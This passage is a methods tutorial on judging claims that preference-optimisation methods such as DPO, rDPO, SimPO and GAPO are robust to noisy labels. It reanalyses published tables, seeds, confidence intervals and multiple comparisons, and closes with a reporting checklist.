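The same benchmark gives a disappointing result for rDPO, which led by a wide margin on film reviews with 40% random flips. Here are the average scores with the largest Llama.

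| Method and data | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original data | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| rDPO, original data | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
| rDPO, after committee cleaning | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

Even after cleaning, rDPO scored below DPO on the original data in all four cases. The natural labels may be responsible, since rDPO assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. But Yeh and Li list one learning rate and one $\beta$ for all preference methods and give no noise rate for rDPO, so poor settings could explain the result equally well. Repeating the test with the noise rate set to zero, which makes rDPO identical to DPO, would show whether the code and settings were at fault.

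Agreement between annotators is often the only available evidence about how noisy human labels are, but different kinds of noise can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose two people agree on 66% of pairs. Each person might make random errors on 22% of all pairs, because $0.78^2 + 0.22^2 \approx 0.66$. Or everyone might agree on 32% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 68%, because 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66.

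In the first case, every pair has a correct label that a robust method could learn, while in the second, two thirds of the pairs have no better response. Two annotators per pair can't distinguish the cases, but ten could, because all ten would agree on about 9% of pairs in the first case and 32% in the second. Collecting ten labels for a few hundred pairs is a useful check before choosing which artificial noise to add.

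### Whether simulated annotators reproduce human rankings

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether preference labels from language models give the same ranking of methods as labels from people. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several methods on each kind of label. People judged the models trained on human labels, and simulated annotators judged the others.

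The two rankings of eleven models had a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. The experimenters had not trained some of these models, so for those only the judge changed between rankings. Without those models, the correlation was 0.94.

That is strong evidence that artificial labels can separate methods as different as reinforcement learning, imitation of the preferred responses, and picking the best of 1,024 samples. Reinforcement learning raised the win rate against an OpenAI model from 44% to 55%, whereas variants of DPO often differ by only one or two points. A correlation of 0.94 across such a varied group could occur even if similar methods were ranked almost at random. The human and simulated experiments also started from the same model, so the correlation doesn't show whether the results carry over to models of other sizes.

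Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators can match the human agreement rate and still be unrealistic. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people on 65% of pairs, about as often as people agreed with each other (66%). But its labels were too consistent, and training on them gave qualitatively different results. In particular, the experiments failed to show properly how responses get worse when a model is trained too hard on a learned reward. The final simulator used 13 annotators, with different language models and prompts, and flipped 25% of their labels at random. A benchmark that uses language models as annotators should include several of them and check how they disagree.

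### A staged test

A staged test changes one thing at a time. It needs only three methods: plain DPO, the winner on the small benchmark and one method that did badly there. The last is worth including because an experimenter who had taken only the leaders from Li's small models would never have seen SimPO's result at 7 billion parameters. With three seeds per method, the plan looks like this:

| Change | What stays the same | New runs |
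|---|---|---|
| Larger model, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | response pairs, flipped labels, true reward | 9 |
| Second model family, at both sizes | response pairs, flipped labels, true reward | 18 |
| HH-RLHF with its own labels and no added flips | the larger model of each family | 18 |

The experimenter should use LoRA at both sizes or at neither, and tune the learning rate separately for each model, with the same search budget for every method. Li's DPO runs took about 20 minutes at 1.5 billion parameters and six hours at 7 billion, or roughly $1 and $18 at $3 an hour. At those prices the 45 runs cost about $660, not counting tuning and evaluation. Runs with longer responses would cost more.

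The experimenter has to write down the expected ranking before the first new run. Otherwise, with two model sizes, two model families and several scores, they can nearly always find a combination in which their favoured method wins. A usable prediction would be that B beats DPO by at least one point in clean preference accuracy on all four models, C comes last, and people prefer B's responses to DPO's on HH-RLHF. The experimenter should also write down which results would count against the prediction, for example an average lead whose whole uncertainty interval lies below one point.

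Three runs on one model can detect only a large lead, so the main analysis should average the runs on each model and treat the four models as the sample. If B's average leads are 2.1, 1.4, 2.6 and 0.9 points, the mean is 1.75 and the 95% t interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9. This interval supports a real lead but doesn't confirm that the lead is at least one point. It may be somewhat too narrow, because two models from the same family are not fully independent.

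HH-RLHF has no true reward, so people have to compare the trained models' responses. If B's responses win 55% of the time, about 800 prompts split across the three seeds give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Any method that needs a noise rate should use one estimated from rechecked labels, as it would in practice.

The next step depends on the stage at which the ranking changes. If the ranking holds on all four models but not on HH-RLHF, the artificial noise probably lacks something important in the human labels, such as a preference for long answers. The designer can add it and rerun the small benchmark. If the ranking changes with model size, a team with a large model should disregard the small benchmark's ranking and compare DPO with the best candidates on the model it plans to use.

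## Checking a published comparison

Few readers will rerun a published comparison, but they can find most of the faults described so far by reading the paper closely. Seven checks are enough, and they work best in this order:

1. State the claim. Write down the two methods, the base model, the source of the labels and the score. Note whether the claim covers only the runs in the table, new runs of the same experiment, or other models as well.
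2. Find what varied between runs. "Three seeds" can mean newly flipped labels, a new data order, or only new answers from one trained model.
3. Count the separate trainings behind each number. If a table shows no spread and the paper mentions no seeds for it, assume one.
4. Recompute the difference in points, and then its interval. If the paper prints every run, subtract run by run and use the paired t formula.
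5. Count the comparisons, including any that the experimenters made while choosing settings.
6. Check how they tuned each method and on which data, and whether the added noise suits one method's assumptions.
7. Limit the conclusion to the model sizes, labels and noise settings in the experiment.

*Learning Where It Matters* is a useful example because one of its main claims has repeated runs and another does not. The paper proposes Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), which scores responses by their average log-probability per token, as SimPO does. For each batch of pairs, GAPO makes a slightly altered copy of the model, the "anchor", by moving the weights in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin. A pair whose margin drops sharply in the copy gets less weight:

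$$w_i = \beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\,\Gamma_i)$$

Here $\Gamma_i$ is the drop in pair $i$'s margin. With the settings for the 7-billion-parameter model ($\beta = 2.5$, $\gamma = 0.1$), the weight is 1.3 for a pair whose margin stays the same and 0.2 for one whose margin drops by 1. The idea is that wrong labels tend to produce fragile margins.

### GAPO against SimPO on a 7-billion-parameter model

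The claim is that Mistral-7B models trained on UltraFeedback with GAPO follow instructions better than those trained with SimPO, on average over new training runs. Across three seeds, GAPO beat SimPO by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points. The preference pairs and test prompts were fixed, so the seeds could have changed only the data order and other randomness in training and text generation.

The mean gain is 3.1 points. The standard deviation of the three gains is 0.67 and the standard error is 0.39, so the paired 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.7 points. This is good evidence for a team that would switch for a gain of one point, but not for a team that needs two. The interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. AlpacaEval 2.0, the paper's main test, has 805 prompts, so by Wang's rule of thumb this choice adds a standard error of up to 1.7 points to a lead measured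 with one answer per prompt.

The GAPO paper rightly reports seed 42, which was used during development, separately from the other three. The headline table uses seed 42, and its scores probably benefit from some selection. GAPO's 38.7% win rate on AlpacaEval is the highest among four perturbation sizes and also among four batch sizes for computing the perturbation. The two searches cover seven settings, which average 37.2%. If all seven were equally good and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would be about 1.4 points too high on average. GAPO's lead over SimPO does not depend on the choice of setting, though, since even its worst setting scored 35.7%, compared with 34.8% for SimPO.

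If the experimenters chose these settings by their AlpacaEval scores, confirming the result also requires new test prompts.

The main table compares GAPO with eight other methods on four base models and three scores, which makes 96 comparisons. The three gains over SimPO have a p-value of 0.016. That would just pass a Bonferroni correction for three scores (a limit of 0.017) but fall far short of one for all 96. It is reasonable to treat SimPO as the main comparison, because GAPO builds on its way of scoring responses.

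GAPO also takes longer to train than SimPO. One pass over the data takes about three hours with GAPO and an hour and a half with SimPO. The experimenters therefore trained SimPO for a second pass, which raised its AlpacaEval score, corrected for response length, from 32.1% to 33.0%. GAPO scored 35.7%, so its lead shrinks from 3.6 to 2.7 points when both methods get three hours. When both got an hour and a half, GAPO scored 31.5%, slightly below SimPO's 32.1%.

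These results support GAPO as a whole, but they are weaker evidence for the paper's explanation of why it works. The paper also combined SimPO with Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), an older technique that perturbs the model's parameters during training but doesn't weight individual pairs. That combination scored 34.9%, 0.8 points below GAPO. GAPO's gains over SimPO in the new-seed runs varied by about that much, so training each method once isn't enough to show that the anchor works better than SAM.

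The headline table offers some evidence about other base models. On the length-corrected AlpacaEval score, GAPO leads SimPO by 3.6 points on Mistral, 0.9 and 2.7 on two versions of Llama 3 8B, and 1.6 on Gemma 2 9B. Treating the four models as the sample gives a mean lead of 2.2 points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 4.1. This is encouraging, but the interval is probably too favourable, because two of the models are closely related and the scores come from the development seed. The comparison also covers only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

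### One run per cell in the noise table

The second claim is that GAPO resists wrong labels better than DPO and Dr. DPO. To test this, the experimenters trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, with up to 40% of the training labels flipped. They followed the protocol from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Dr. DPO.

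The noise table gives one number per cell, with no spread or seeds. The paper answers "Yes" to a standard conference question about statistical significance, but the repeated runs it refers to were on Mistral. The table of training settings also omits Pythia. A reader should therefore assume one training run per cell.

Putting the two papers' results for random flips side by side reveals a further problem. The figures are percentages of test pairs ranked correctly.

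| Flipped labels | DPO, *Learning Where It Matters* | DPO, Wu and colleagues | Dr. DPO, both papers | GAPO | GAPO minus Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 66.8 | +0.6 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | +0.2 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 61.3 | 64.2 | 64.9 | +0.7 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | +0.1 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 55.2 | 58.8 | 59.8 | +1.0 |

The two papers report the same Dr. DPO scores, to the first decimal, at all five noise rates. If scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of just half a point, five new runs would all match the old scores this closely less than once in a million attempts. The later paper therefore probably took the scores from the earlier one, although rerunning the original code with the original seeds could also reproduce them. If it did take them, GAPO's lead includes the effects of every difference between the two groups'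 set-ups, such as the starting model and which labels they flipped.

The two papers' DPO scores agree at 10% and 30% noise but differ by 0.3, 1.6 and 1.8 points at the other three rates. In the later paper, DPO's score rises from 62.3% to 62.9% between 10% and 20% noise, while Wu and colleagues report a fall of one point. The three disagreements correspond to a standard deviation of about one point for a single run. The difference between two single runs would therefore have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is larger than any of GAPO's leads over Dr. DPO.

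The five noise rates are not a substitute for five separate runs, because a slightly better starting model could raise all five of GAPO's scores by half a point. GAPO's average lead across the five rates is 0.5 points, and the t formula gives an interval of about 0.1 to 1.0. This interval excludes zero, but the difference in starting models alone could produce it.

If scores vary by one point between runs, confirming a half-point lead would take more than 60 unpaired runs per method. A lead that small would not affect most teams' choice of method.

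### Whether GAPO is more robust or simply better

GAPO's lead over DPO under random flips is larger, between 2.0 and 4.3 points in the later paper's table. At 0%, 20% and 40% noise, where the paper appears to have its own DPO scores, the lead is 3.5, 2.0 and 2.8 points. GAPO therefore probably ranks HH-RLHF pairs better than DPO with this model, even though each score comes from one run.

It is unclear whether noise harms GAPO less than DPO, because the answer depends on which paper's DPO scores the reader uses. With the later paper's scores, GAPO's lead falls from 3.5 points without added flips to 2.8 points at 40% flips, a robustness gain of −0.7. With the scores from Wu and colleagues, the lead rises from 3.2 to 4.6 points, a robustness gain of +1.4.

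Measurements of GAPO's weights also suggest that most of its advantage doesn't come from detecting flips. In an experiment with 20% random flips, flipped pairs ended with an average weight 16.9% below that of correct pairs. Weighting the pairs this way lowers the effective noise rate only from 20% to about 17%. In the results of Wu and colleagues, DPO loses about 3.7 points as noise rises from 10% to 30%, so lowering noise by three percentage points would recover roughly half a point. Length normalisation could account for some of the remaining lead. The Pythia table doesn't include SimPO, which would help to test this because it also normalises by length but has no anchor.

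In tests on HH-RLHF, 0% means only that the experimenters added no errors. The training and test labels still contain human mistakes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the original labels are noisy and interpret Dr. DPO's lead at 0% as a sign of this, but Dr. DPO could also lead because it trains this model better.

Their own results also show why a single score can mislead. When they flipped 40% of the labels, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% to 61.7%, probably because of chance or some unreported difference. The same table reports relative gains, which look larger than gains in points. For example, it lists Dr. DPO's accuracy advantage over DPO at 40% flips as 6.52%, which is a difference of 3.6 points.

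### Larger gaps under length-dependent flips

*Learning Where It Matters* also flipped labels according to response length to create a learnable bias towards shorter answers.

| Flipped labels | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

At noise levels of 20% and above, GAPO leads Dr. DPO by 9.1, 8.3 and 7.1 points. If the standard deviation of a single run is one point, the smallest of these leads is about five standard deviations of the difference between two runs. It would fall within two only if the standard deviation of a single run were about 2.5 points or more. That is possible, because training can be less stable under this kind of noise, but it is unlikely to explain three large gaps. GAPO probably does beat Dr. DPO at these settings.

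The comparison with DPO is less clear. DPO drops from 63.3% to 51.7% when 10% of the labels are flipped, then rises to 54.3% at 20%. The drop could come from the model switching to length as its main cue, but a single failed training run could produce the same result. GAPO's 11.6-point lead at 10% noise depends entirely on that one DPO run. At 40%, the two methods tie at 52.0%, so the table doesn't show that GAPO beats DPO at every noise level.

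Dr. DPO's settings need checking too. Wu and colleagues used $\beta' = 1$ by default and found that the best value shrinks as noise increases. Their evidence comes from random flips, so it is unclear which value would suit a length bias. A fair rerun would use as many trials to tune $\beta'$ as to tune GAPO's settings.

The most useful new runs would train DPO, Dr. DPO, SimPO and GAPO on five new sets of length-dependent flips at 10% and five at 40%. These 40 runs would show whether DPO's collapse at 10% is typical and whether GAPO's advantage comes from the anchor or from length normalisation.

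| Claim | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GAPO beats SimPO on Mistral-7B | three new seeds, 1.4 to 4.7 points | holds for this training set-up |
| The anchor works better than SAM | 0.8 points, one run each | needs more runs |
| GAPO beats DPO under random flips | 2.0 to 4.3 points, one run each | likely |
| GAPO beats Dr. DPO under random flips | 0.1 to 1.0 points, one run each | needs more runs |
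| GAPO loses less than DPO to random flips | sign depends on the baseline | needs more runs |
| GAPO beats Dr. DPO at 20 to 40% length-dependent flips | 7.1 to 9.1 points, one run each | likely, but worth repeating |

### A reporting checklist

Authors can make such an audit much easier by reporting the following:

- the main comparison and the smallest difference that would matter
- the base models, the training labels and the true reward, if there is one
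- each noise rule with its parameters, and the noise rate counted after flipping
- what each seed changed, and which seeds the methods shared
- the number of separate trainings and the score of every run, including failures
- the mean difference, its interval, and the sources of variation that the interval covers
- the number of test pairs or prompts
- the number of comparisons and any correction for them
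- the settings tried for each method, the data and seeds used to choose them, and the training time
- any noise rate or clean labels given to a method
- any scores taken from another paper

### Two model result statements

For a resolved difference, the Mistral result could read:

> Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback scored 3.1 points higher on average with GAPO than with SimPO. The average covers three new seeds, with gains of 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29, and excludes the development seed. The 95% paired t interval, 1.4 to 4.7, reflects variation from retraining but not from the choice of test prompts. GAPO took about twice as long to train.

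An unresolved difference needs just as much detail. This example uses invented results for a repeated test at 20% random flips:

> On Pythia-2.8B with 20% of labels flipped at random, GAPO ranked an average of 0.6 percentage points more test pairs correctly than Dr. DPO over five seeds (leads of +1.5, −0.4, +0.9, −0.2 and +1.2; 95% paired t interval −0.5 to 1.7). Each seed used newly flipped labels and a new data order, which were the same for both methods. These runs do not establish which method is better, but they make a lead of two points or more unlikely for either one.
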